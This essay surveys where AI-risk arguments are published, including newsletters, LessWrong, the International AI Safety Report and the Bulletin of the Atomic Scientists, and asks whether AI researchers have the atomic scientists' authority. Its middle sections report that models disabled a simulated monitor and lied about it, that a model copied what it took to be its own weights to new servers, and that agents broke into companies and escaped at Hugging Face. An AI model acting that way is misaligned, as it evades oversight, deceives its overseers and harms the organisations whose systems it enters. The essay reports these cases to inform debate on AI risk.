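Much of the best-informed writing on AI is self-published. Narayanan and Kapoor write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, named after their 2025 essay, in which they argue that institutions will take decades to absorb AI and that plans should not centre on superintelligence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, started Import AI in 2016 and uses it to summarise new research papers, usually once a week. The journalist Timothy B. Lee sells subscriptions to Understanding AI, where he covers the technology for non-technical readers. Kapoor has used both the fastest and the slowest of these formats, since he also helped write the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

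The Center for AI Safety publishes the AI Safety Newsletter about every two weeks for readers with no technical background. In July 2026, *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered new models from three companies and an open letter about economic disruption. By 18 August, the same three writers were reporting new details about the break-in at Hugging Face. *AISN #79* described how OpenAI's agents had communicated and cooperated beforehand. Hendrycks and Hiscott also work on AI Frontiers, which shares a funder with the newsletter.

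Unlike an open letter, a newsletter appears on a regular schedule, and its author can return to a subject whenever the facts change. But it depends heavily on that author, and usually ends when they lose interest or take another job. No editor has to check whether the author has missed an obvious objection. When Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecast is wrong, they explain why in their own newsletter and the forecasters answer in theirs, so a reader who subscribes to only one may never see the reply.

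### Forums

Many arguments about AI risk first appear on LessWrong, an online forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Anyone can open an account, although moderators screen newcomers. Readers do much of an editor's work by voting posts up or down, and the votes of users with a high score count for more. On comments, they can vote separately on whether they agree, which lets them mark an argument as both useful and wrong. The Alignment Forum runs on the same software and is limited to technical work on making AI do what people intend. Only approved members can post there directly, and their posts also appear on LessWrong.

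Writers get replies faster on forums such as LessWrong than from the magazines or panels. A serious objection may appear within an hour, in public and on the same page as the original post. LessWrong users also hold a yearly review in which they vote on which older posts have held up.

The votes come from people who chose to join, though, many because they were already worried about AI. A high score shows that a post persuaded that group. Posts also tend to assume familiarity with years of earlier discussion and its vocabulary, which a legislator's assistant won't have. The Bulletin employs professional journalists to remove this obstacle, which voting systems don't do.

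### One claim in three formats

A publication's format affects how clearly it can convey the claim that people could lose control of advanced AI. The Center for AI Safety's short 2023 statement names extinction as the danger but does not mention control. Someone who mainly feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could have signed it as readily as someone who feared the AI itself. A commentary in Fortune (2026) cited the statement as a warning about rogue AI that the world had failed to heed. That is a fair reading of what many signatories believed, but the statement leaves out the reasoning that would confirm it.

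The International AI Safety Report has a section on the claim that people could lose control of AI. It defines loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. Bengio and colleagues then split the claim into three conditions that would all have to hold.

1. The system must be capable enough. It would have to hide what it is doing, carry out long plans and resist attempts to stop it.
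2. It must tend to use those abilities against people's wishes. Someone might instruct it to, or training might give it a goal nobody intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.
3. People must deploy it somewhere it has, or can gain, the access to do serious damage, such as a power grid or a cloud computing service.

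The evidence comes mostly from laboratories. Researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and some of the models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. In the same study, a model copied what it took to be its own code to new servers. But the writers note that agents still failed on long tasks and that these behaviours were crude and usually easy to detect. They conclude that the systems of 2025 could not cause a loss of control, but that the length of task an agent could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

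The report keeps the reasons and summarizes the disagreement. Some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time. The report cites published work for each side without choosing between them. It gives no probability, calling this a risk of "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". On remedies, it describes research such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. It also explains that keeping AI away from critical systems would reduce both risks and benefits, but it doesn't tell ministers which to choose.

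Other researchers can build on a careful definition. Gruetzemacher (2026) adopted the report's definition of "loss of control" for a plan for responding to a system that is already out of control. Politicians and journalists use the phrase more loosely. In The New York Times' *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Nate Soares, who criticized the July letter's wording, noted that President Xi Jinping had warned of a "loss of control" over AI. Some people took Xi to mean humanity losing control of the technology, but the phrase could also refer to a government losing control of an industry.

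An edited article can examine one part of the claim in depth. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in June 2026, disputes the idea that governments will let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The technical argument is that enemies could fool such a system by manipulating its inputs, and that there is no data on nuclear wars to train it on. The political argument is stronger, because leaders don't give up the most important decision of their lives, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. The author thinks AI makes war more likely in other ways, such as through a new class of missiles that could cut leaders' response time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

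In the report's terms, this is an argument against the third condition, at least for nuclear weapons. It is far more persuasive than the statement that "others" find catastrophe implausible, because a reader can check each step. But the commentary covers only access that people choose to give, whereas the report's definition includes access that a system gains for itself. Six weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into companies that had never given them access. Nuclear command systems are presumably much harder to break into than a software company, but the argument now has to show that too.

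Magazines also let writers overstate. In *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of Noema, took the Hugging Face break-in as a sign that the transition has already begun. By the report's definition, an escape that people notice and end is a serious failure but not a loss of control. Zvi Mowshowitz takes a view between these two in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, arguing that people who hold control in name but cannot exercise it have already lost it. All three uses of "loss of control" are defensible, but a reader who sees the phrase in a headline cannot tell which one the author means.

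Proposed remedies vary even more by format. The Fortune commentary calls for a "global shutdown of advanced AI development" by controlling or eliminating the advanced chips it depends on. Fortune can publish this demand because it attaches a notice that such views are the author's alone. The International AI Safety Report has a similar disclaimer but still avoids recommendations, because governments with opposite policies must be able to use it.

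The consensus format leaves out a lot that Bengio says elsewhere. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, he called uncontrolled AI an "unprecedented threat" and accused the leading companies of offering no convincing technical solutions. Events since the February report explain some of the difference, but the report's rules would have excluded that kind of judgement about companies at any time. Almost none of these texts include probabilities, so readers who want a number mostly have to look for one person's estimate in an interview or on a forum.

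### What no outlet yet combines

Existing publications offer AI researchers an editor, a regular schedule, a panel of international experts and a place for quick replies, but no single one offers all four. AI Frontiers offers the most of these, but it is less than two years old and its editor is not separate from the organisation that funds it. The International AI Safety Report has by far the broadest group of experts, but its writers cannot make recommendations or sign a dissent. LessWrong allows quick replies, in a form that few outsiders would read.

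The most valuable addition may be an editor who routinely commissions both sides of a dispute and follows up with them a year later. Asterisk has shown that people from opposing camps will take part. Hinton and Narayanan have both advised on the same report. An editor with a standing invitation to its contributors could ask them to debate loss of control publicly, using the report's definition as common ground.

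## How has the Bulletin itself covered AI?

The Bulletin has published articles on AI for about a decade and employs an editor for the subject, so researchers who want an editor and a regular schedule might not need to start a publication of their own. In December 2025 one of its contributors argued that the Bulletin was well placed to supply the independent voices that the AI debate needs.

### How AI entered the magazine

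Mecklin told Benedict that his interest in AI went back to about 2006, five years before he joined the Bulletin. He had lived near the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, a small research center in Pensacola, Florida, and had gone to evening talks by someone he knew there. The talks convinced him that AI would matter a great deal.

When Mecklin arrived, the Bulletin covered nuclear risk, climate and biosecurity. The biosecurity section gradually became "disruptive technologies", though biosecurity now has its own section again. Mecklin saw the new name as an opportunity to cover AI, because he could think of nothing more disruptive. The early AI articles dealt with ethics. By his account, they made the Bulletin a natural place for people who feared a superintelligence that might "turn us all into pets or kill us all".

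In September 2023, ten months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Bulletin devoted an issue to AI. None of its six issues in 2025 had AI as its main theme, although the anniversary issue that December contained several articles on it. For the anniversary, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) also reopened 22 articles from its archive, and only one, the journalist Dawn Stover's "Will AI make us crazy?" from 2023, was about AI. An anniversary selection naturally favours older articles by figures such as Albert Einstein and Hans Bethe, so the choice is weak evidence of what the editors care about now.

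### Corporate power

The Bulletin's most ambitious AI project seems to be *The AI Power Trip* (2025), a year-long series that it announced in October 2025 and that the Future of Life Institute helped fund. The series is about how the people and organisations developing AI are gaining control over government, information, energy and the arms industry. Mecklin said it would include major investigative reporting.

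This work suits journalists more than scientists. In the newsletter that announced the series, the journalist Jeremy Hsu reported economists' warnings that a new American visa fee would keep out the foreign talent that US AI research depends on. Two months later, in *When It All Comes Crashing Down*, Hsu (2025) described Silicon Valley's trillion-dollar investment in generative AI as a possible bubble and considered who would bear the costs if it burst.

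The Bulletin's *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) explains why utilities need accurate forecasts of data centres' electricity demand. If utilities expect too much demand, they overbuild and their customers pay for it, while if they expect too little, they risk blackouts.

The articles that Sara Goudarzi, the Bulletin's editor for disruptive technologies, chose for a review of 2025 focused on the growing influence of large technology companies on government and the economy. An outside publication is well suited to this subject because an engineer at one of those companies can hardly investigate their own employer. But a company could have too much power even if its models always followed instructions, so researchers who fear that models will become uncontrollable need a publication that also covers how models behave.

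### Who writes, and about which risks

A run of twelve items from around the 2024 US election in the Bulletin's *artificial intelligence* archive gives some idea of its mix of contributors. The Bulletin's own journalists produced four of them, Abi Olvera, an editorial fellow, wrote two, and outside contributors wrote the other six. The outside contributors included Walter Scheirer, a computer scientist, and Petra Molnar, who wrote about surveillance technology at the American border.

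Four of the twelve were about elections or democracy, as expected at that time of year, and two were about nuclear weapons. None had loss of control in its title. Scheirer urged the incoming Trump administration to concentrate on "real—not speculative—concerns". Olvera argued that AI could strengthen democracy, and Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero examined what the comparison between AI and the atomic bomb gets right and wrong. So the Bulletin does publish writers who doubt the more alarming claims about AI, including the analogy its own history suggests.

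The anniversary issue had more on AI. By my count, half of its twelve forward-looking articles dealt with AI or algorithms. I counted by subject rather than by the editors' sections.

Two of those six appeared outside the technology section. Héloïse Fayet wrote about how a flood of data, some of it deceptive, could cause misperceptions in a nuclear crisis. Steph Batalis and Vikram Venkatram wrote about what AI and biological engineering mean for biosecurity. In the technology section, Jacob Shapiro and Vestal McIntyre described what happens to politics when anyone can fake a convincing video, and Trenton Ford blamed social media algorithms for much of society's discord. Olvera called for researchers from many fields to work together on AI while leaders are still making choices that could last for generations.

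Disinformation is also the most concrete link between AI and nuclear risk. The Bulletin's annual report highlights an example from Ethan Beaty's prize-winning article. During the hostilities between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a fake audio clip circulated in which a Pakistani commander seemed to declare a nuclear alert.

The editors often assign an AI article to the section that covers the harm. In September 2026 the biosecurity editor, Matt Field, handled Steph Guerra's opinion piece *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026). Scientists had recently shown that AI can help produce novel viruses, and Guerra wanted several layers of defence in place before anyone demonstrated an AI-enabled weapon. An editor who knows biosecurity can judge whether such defences are plausible. The Bulletin has no comparable older section for loss of control, so coverage of that risk depends more on the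 technology editor.

Researchers from frontier labs are hard to find among these authors. The Bulletin has had more success getting industry figures on stage. At its November 2025 fund-raising evening, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, discussed AI with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who sits on the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors. The contract's declaration about shareholdings may deter some lab employees from writing, but perhaps most have never thought of pitching to the Bulletin.

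### AI and nuclear war

The Bulletin has covered AI in nuclear decision-making more persistently than any other AI risk. In July 2025 it helped host an assembly of Nobel laureates and nuclear experts at the University of Chicago, and the programme included AI in nuclear command systems, according to *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) from Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists that works on disarmament. That December the Bulletin published an article on the lessons of the UN's first resolution on AI in nuclear decision-making.

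A second assembly met from 14 to 16 July 2026 at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence near Rome. More than 200 people took part, including AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026). In their final declaration, the participants ask for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. They also ask governments to prevent fully automated self-improvement of AI unless people can monitor it and, if necessary, stop it. They recall in the preamble to *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026) that the world once missed a chance to avoid living in permanent fear of nuclear weapons.

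The day after the signing, the Bulletin published *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026), which presented the combination of AI and nuclear weapons as rapidly eroding human control over existential decisions. The Bulletin was involved in the events it covered. It had hosted the first assembly, and Daniel Holz, who chairs its Science and Security Board, spoke at the press conference in Rome. Readers could compare its report with Clarke's, published by the Arms Control Association. Clarke also quoted Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who thought the declaration's practical value would depend on what governments and developers did next.

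Eleven weeks later the Bulletin returned to the subject with *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026). Slovic and Lin argue that existing AI systems could help cause a nuclear war by amplifying the blind spots in leaders' thinking, speeding up escalation, or overwhelming decision-makers with information during a crisis. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin is a cyber policy researcher who sits on the Science and Security Board. Neither is known for building AI, but their argument is mostly about human judgement. The editors tagged the article with "sole authority", the American rule that lets a president order a nuclear strike alone, and "psychic numbing", people's tendency to feel less as the number of victims grows.

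Their article reads like a reply to a commentary that AI Frontiers had published four months earlier, in June. Its author began with a King's College London study in which language models, playing out international crises, resorted to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time, and then argued that no leader would hand such a decision to a machine. Slovic and Lin argue that a president who keeps full authority could still make a terrible decision because of what an AI system supplied, so keeping a human in charge is not a sufficient safeguard.

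### Loss of control

In its coverage of Rome, the Bulletin mostly uses "control" when discussing people who let machines into nuclear decisions. The declaration's clause on self-improving AI is closer to the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control. *AI for peace*, a summary of the Bulletin's article by the Mexican university UDLAP, also mentions a call for a coordinated slowdown in frontier research.

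Even so, the Bulletin mostly treats AI as something that concentrates power or makes an older danger worse. In an interview, the podcaster Liron Shapira pressed Holz on why the people who set the Clock do not put rogue AI first. One reason may be that much of the Bulletin's expertise is in nuclear weapons, climate and biology. Its coverage is reasonable for readers who want to know how AI affects those dangers, but it leaves out much of what worries the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*.

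### Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on frontier AI risk and governance, wrote "Stopping the Clock on catastrophic AI risk" for the Bulletin's anniversary issue. He writes that AI can already create new global risks and aggravate existing ones. Some of the world's most powerful companies are driving its development, and rivalry between states increasingly affects it. He concludes that independent voices on the science, risks and governance of AI are needed more than ever, and that the Bulletin can provide them.

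*Introduction* (Goudarzi, 2025) quotes another part of the argument, that experts are "nowhere near a consensus view on what the next decade of AI holds". Ó hÉigeartaigh calls this disagreement a "radical uncertainty". Because experts disagree, the public needs somewhere to compare their reasons, whereas a signed statement might be enough if they agreed. Companies and governments with a stake in the outcome are poor hosts for that discussion.

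The case for independent voices is therefore strong, but it is less clear that the Bulletin should be the one to gather them. Its most-read article of 2025 was Nephew's on Iran's Fordow plant, so readers evidently turn to the Bulletin in a nuclear crisis. They might not do the same if an AI agent escaped from a lab, because they may not expect an organisation named after atomic scientists to have answers about AI.

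The comparison is a little unfair, since 2025 had no AI emergency on the scale of the strikes on Iran. But Nephew's article benefited from the reputation the Bulletin had built over decades of nuclear coverage, and the Bulletin's AI coverage would need a comparable reputation before such an emergency happened.

AI researchers also tend to publish elsewhere. The day after Slovic and Lin's article appeared, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published in TIME, which has a far more general readership than the Bulletin. Bengio and the International AI Safety Report's lead writers had published in Transformer, and technical researchers often post first on LessWrong. Ó hÉigeartaigh has also written for The Wire China, arguing that American companies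 are racing to artificial general intelligence but China isn't.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, borrowed the Bulletin's Doomsday Clock for an essay in a personal newsletter rather than in the Bulletin. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) responded to warnings from Anthropic researchers that had gone viral that month.

These choices reflect researchers' habits, which an editor can change by asking. Mecklin found that leading scientists readily took the Bulletin's calls. Aguirre, Javorsky and Tegmark, all of the Future of Life Institute, have written for it about AI and nuclear risk. Persuading people like them to write for it about AI alone would be harder.

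### Extending the Bulletin or starting afresh

Mecklin told Benedict that the Bulletin has no competitors because nobody else covers man-made existential risks as a whole. But it now has competitors in covering AI alone. AI Frontiers publishes expert commentary every week, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* covers many of the same topics as The AI Power Trip. It describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI War".

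Extending the Bulletin would be quicker and cheaper than founding another magazine. It already has editors, fund-raisers, a website and a place in thousands of libraries. Its fellowships also train writers. Olvera wrote repeatedly about AI as an editorial fellow, Ford is a former fellow, and the 2026 call for fellows in AI could bring in more. A researcher who writes about AI-designed viruses would get an editor who knows biosecurity, which would be hard for a new AI magazine to offer.

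At the Bulletin, AI would always have to compete with three other subjects for space and money. One technology editor can't easily judge a dispute about whether a training method makes models deceptive. The board members who objected to including climate change in 2007 would have had a stronger case if such disputes had filled half the magazine.

Politics is another difficulty. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) opens its November issue with an essay that criticizes the Trump administration and has "Trump, MAGA, DOGE" in its title. Concern about AI currently crosses party lines; Steve Bannon, for example, signed the superintelligence statement. But conservatives who distrust the Bulletin on climate might dismiss an article about AI because it appeared there. A publication devoted to AI could avoid taking sides on other issues.

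A new magazine could also assume more technical knowledge and write its own rules for authors who work at frontier labs. But it would start with few readers outside the field and would compete with AI Frontiers for authors and donors. Strengthening AI Frontiers, including by making it more independent of the Center for AI Safety, looks more sensible than founding a third publication.

The Bulletin and a specialist magazine could divide the work. Arguments about how AI affects weapons, biology or energy belong in the Bulletin, whose editors and readers already know those fields. Detailed disputes about loss of control suit the specialist magazine better, and the Bulletin could reprint the most important exchanges for its wider audience. The Bulletin already lets others reprint its work. For example, an American clean-energy group reposted the opening of Hsu's article on the AI bubble. Under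 the Bulletin's standard contract, authors give it six months of exclusivity, so the editors would have to waive that clause for anything the two magazines shared.

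## Do AI researchers have the authority that the atomic scientists had?

A specialist magazine about loss of control over AI would need readers to trust its authors on matters that most readers cannot check. The founders of the Bulletin needed the same trust and had good grounds to expect it, because the world knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, physicists agreed about its effects, and many Bulletin authors had helped to build it. AI researchers also write about something they have built, but their worst fears are forecasts, and they disagree about how seriously to take them.

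Philosophers use the term "argument from expertise" for the reasoning that a claim is probably true because people who know the subject believe it. This is a sensible way to form beliefs about physics or medicine, but it works only when the claim lies within the experts' subject and most of them agree on it.

### What Hiroshima settled

Oppenheimer (1953), in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, told the Bulletin's readers how a single unopposed plane dropped one bomb on Hiroshima, with the energy of about 15,000 tons of TNT, and killed more than 70,000 people. Nobody needed a physicist to tell them that such a weapon could destroy a city. In June 1947 the Bulletin printed Sylvia Eberhart's report on a survey of American opinion, in which a third of the respondents could not explain what the United Nations was for, but few doubted the power of the bomb (summarised in Scoop's *I Told You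 So. You Damned Fools*).

The scientists had much less influence before Hiroshima. In June 1945, a month before the first test explosion, a group at the project's Chicago laboratory warned the government in the Franck Report how destructive the weapon would be, and proposed demonstrating it to Japanese observers before using it on a city. Rabinowitch, later the Bulletin's first editor, was heavily involved in writing the report. The government did not follow the group's advice, and in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Kennette Benedict's Interview*, Benedict says it is unclear how seriously the government took the report.

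The atomic scientists knew nearly as much in June 1945 as in December, when the Bulletin began, but in June they could only forecast, because no atomic bomb had yet been detonated. They were also writing in secret, so they had no chance to persuade the public. AI researchers can at least publish, but otherwise their position is closer to the atomic scientists' position in June than in December.

However, the Bulletin's central warning, that humanity might destroy itself, was also a forecast. It was based on a single terrible case and the assumption that more and larger bombs would follow. Oppenheimer recalled that the founders expected ten bombs, then a hundred, and eventually perhaps a hundred thousand, with yields rising from ten thousand tons to maybe a hundred million. He admitted that they did not know this but had "very good reason to think" it. They were roughly right about the numbers,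 since the world's stockpile peaked at around 70,000 warheads in the 1980s.

AI researchers also have cases to start from. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July 2026. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, the computer scientist Dawn Song wrote that her team's tests show AI agents finding and exploiting weaknesses in real software. Slovic and Lin's argument about nuclear war requires even less forecasting, since it depends only on AI systems that already exist.

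The case that AI could cause human extinction requires more than extrapolating from these examples. Many of the arguments rely on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about where that would lead. Nobody can estimate the effects of a model ten times as capable in the way that a physicist in 1946 could estimate the blast from a bomb ten times as large.

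Waiting for an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima would still be a bad policy. Loss of control may be impossible to reverse, so by the time a disaster convinced everyone, it might be too late to act. But people who write about this risk have to persuade readers with arguments, whereas the Bulletin's contributors could point to a ruined city.

### How far AI researchers agree

Physicists argued bitterly about who should control the bomb, but they agreed on what it would do to a city. That agreement had limits, since in early 1950 nobody yet knew how to make a hydrogen bomb work. AI researchers disagree about the danger itself, so a reader who wants to defer to the experts must first decide which ones. Prizes don't help the reader choose. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning (LeCun and Manyika 2026, *Learning Abstractions*, introduction), but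 Hinton and Bengio warn of catastrophe, while LeCun thinks the fear is misplaced.

Surveys can at least show how common each view is, and opinion seems to have moved towards caution. In April 2025, Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which four in ten AI researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 per cent supported it. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, a stronger demand than not developing it as quickly as possible. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of researcher, so the size of the change is uncertain.

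People can want to slow down AI development for many reasons, including job losses. A team at University College London therefore asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports the team's conclusion that most are not. The figure in the title of Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) apparently comes from the same survey.

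That headline overstates the survey's findings. People asked an open question about their greatest worry mostly name what comes to mind first. A researcher who thought there was a one-in-ten chance of extinction within thirty years could still reasonably answer "misinformation", because it is already happening. The survey is good evidence that extinction is not the first worry most AI researchers think of, but it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is.

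Researchers at the frontier labs may also see things differently from the rest of the field. For *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), Severin Field interviewed 25 AI researchers about recursive self-improvement. Field writes that those at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind worry most about automating their own job. Twenty-five interviews are too few to give reliable percentages, but the finding is consistent with a statement that more than a thousand lab employees signed that July.

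#### Why they disagree

Field had already tried to explain the disagreement in a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts. The experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people may be unable to control. According to Intelligibberish, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. This idea is one of the main reasons to think that a system could resist control without anyone intending it.

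The experts who worried least were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Intelligibberish concludes that most researchers are unworried because they have not studied the question. That may be right, but the same correlation would appear if people who were already worried were more likely to read about AI safety. An expert might also know the argument well under another name. To separate these explanations, someone would have to show the arguments to experts who were unfamiliar with them and see how many changed their minds.

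Field also asked when people should build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most things as well as a person can. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the options ranged from "never" to as fast as possible, with results given separately for each career group. This is a question about policy, so two experts could agree entirely on the risk and still choose different answers.

#### The 2023 survey

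The best-known estimates come from 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question was about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that individual estimates range from effectively zero to near certainty, partly because "doom" can mean anything from extinction to permanent disempowerment.

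Sixty-eight per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Someone can expect AI to turn out well and still think the remaining risk is far too high, but that position is hard to express in an open letter.

Critics objected to the survey's wording and funding. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes that AI Impacts had received money from Effective Altruism Funds and other backers of a movement that has campaigned on existential risk. Some researchers suspected that the funding had influenced how the questions framed extinction. Grace replied that at least one survey should ask about extinction. AI Impacts adds in its *FAQ* that the team asked the question in four versions, and that one produced a median of 10 per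 cent and the rest about 5.

This is a good answer on extinction, but wording made a large difference elsewhere in the same survey. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116, 69 years later, although the two milestones are nearly the same. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the equivalent date in a 2022 survey. People who build AI systems are evidently not practised at forecasting how those systems will affect the world. Their estimates are weak evidence of how large the risk is, though they are good evidence that many AI researchers take it seriously.

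Estimates are much higher among people who have chosen to spend time on the subject. Fifty-nine attendees of a 2026 meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. At the Harvard event, the audience's mean was 50.5 per cent before anyone had spoken, though the question differed slightly from the one in 2023. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. An editor who recruited only people like these would give readers a misleading picture of the field, even if the minority turned out to be right.

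### Building a thing and judging its politics

Knowing how a bomb works does not tell anyone whether to build another, and the atomic scientists disagreed about what followed from that. In Benedict's paraphrase, the Franck Report says that the scientists had a duty, as citizens who understood the weapon better than anyone else, to explain how dangerous it was, but does not claim that they should make policy. Kaiser and Wilson likewise describe the Bulletin's later contributors as public citizens.

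Edward Teller took the opposite view in the Bulletin of March 1950. He granted that people who work on atomic weapons have a "grave responsibility", but he thought that scientists only find out how the laws of nature operate. It was "not the scientist's job" to decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb or how to use it, and he thought the American people and their elected representatives should make those decisions.

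Both sides left the final decision to politicians, but they disagreed about whether scientists should advise on it. Teller's position is hard to keep to. In the same article, he urged other physicists to work on the hydrogen bomb, which amounts to advice on whether the country should have one.

In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, Torenberg (2026) makes a modern version of Teller's argument. Erik Torenberg works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, and wrote the essay during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over military use of the company's models. He imagines that a private company had built the atomic bomb and offered it to President Truman with a switch that disabled it over cities. He admits that the right response is not obvious. But he argues that if AI is as powerful as Anthropic's chief executive believes, the company already holds a weapon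 of this kind, and the only remaining choice is "whom to entrust" with it. Critics of the government's demands must then, in his view, explain why someone other than the government deserves that power.

This is a serious argument against letting a company overrule an elected government. It does not apply to researchers who explain a danger in print, because readers can ignore an article. Torenberg also assumes that the decision to build has already been made. That decision has not been made for superintelligence, and the people who signed the 2025 statement were trying to influence it.

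A researcher's technical knowledge covers some parts of the debate much better than others. Someone who trains models can speak with authority about whether the models deceive their users in tests, but a diplomat is a better guide to whether China would honour a treaty. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected of AI by 2035. They disagreed about almost everything, but more than 80 per cent expected fragmented governance, and only 5 per cent thought that domestic regulators and courts would keep pace with the technology. An AI magazine would need authors like these for half of its subject. The atomic scientists recognised early that they needed experts from other fields. They invited economists and sociologists to a conference in Chicago on the consequences of the bomb, and the Bulletin published the anthropologist Gregory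 Bateson.

Eminence in one field can also lend weight to opinions about another. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* reported that mathematicians had expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI. Mathematicians know what AI can already do in mathematics, though they have no special insight into whether an AI would seek power. Klainerman cites a *Le Monde* article whose headline quotes a complaint that OpenAI had "annihilated my field of research". Such complaints are first-hand testimony about how fast AI is advancing, which is one part of the case for worrying.

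Expertise also goes out of date. Oppenheimer complained in 1953 that two leading figures of the Manhattan Project, one of them the officer who had run it, had publicly doubted the evidence for Soviet atomic weapons. They no longer had access to the secret evidence, and Oppenheimer thought they were wrong. Expertise goes out of date faster in AI. A researcher who left a frontier lab a year ago has not seen its latest unreleased models, and those who still work there may not be free to describe them. An editor should ask where and how recently an author worked on the systems in question.

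### Printing opponents side by side

The Bulletin published such disagreements without trying to settle them first. In January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, Truman announced that the United States would continue work on the hydrogen bomb. The March issue carried Teller's article and one by Einstein, and Scoop quotes from both.

Einstein called the attempt to gain security through national armament "a disastrous illusion". He argued that to stay ahead, the United States would need bases around the world and heavily armed allies. At home it would have to check its citizens' loyalty, and the press and schools would become instruments of propaganda. He thought the only way out was to build trust with the Soviet Union through give and take. Teller thought physicists had been away from weapons work for long enough. "Hydrogen bombs will not produce themselves," he wrote.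 In 1939, when scientists were keen to start on an atomic bomb, a colonel had dismissed the idea, saying that weapons do not win wars. Teller wrote that the scientists now sounded like that colonel.

Readers of that issue could see that Einstein and Teller both took the weapon seriously but disagreed about the Soviet Union and the duties of scientists. A joint statement could not have shown this, because they could not have agreed on a text. But the two men hardly engaged with each other. Einstein wrote about what an arms race would do to the country, and Teller about what physicists should do next. An editor who wanted a real exchange would have asked each to reply to the other.

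Printing the same people over many years also makes it easier to see when they change their minds. Benedict notes that Teller called for world government and international control of atomic energy in the Bulletin's early days, then changed sides after the Soviet test. She says the disagreement was also "inside each scientist". AI researchers change their minds as well. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI models on human feedback, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Editors who had printed his earlier view could ask him what evidence changed it.

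An AI magazine could publish Bengio or Hinton alongside LeCun. LeCun explained his ideas at length in *Dædalus*, an academic journal, in 2026, so he is willing to appear in edited publications. Narayanan and Kapoor already answer their critics in their newsletter. Choosing the question would be harder, because these sceptics doubt different things. LeCun doubts that intelligence brings any wish to dominate, which is a claim about how AI systems work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations take decades to adopt a technology, which is mostly a claim about people. Bengio would need a different reply to each, and a general debate on whether AI is dangerous would let them all repeat their existing arguments.

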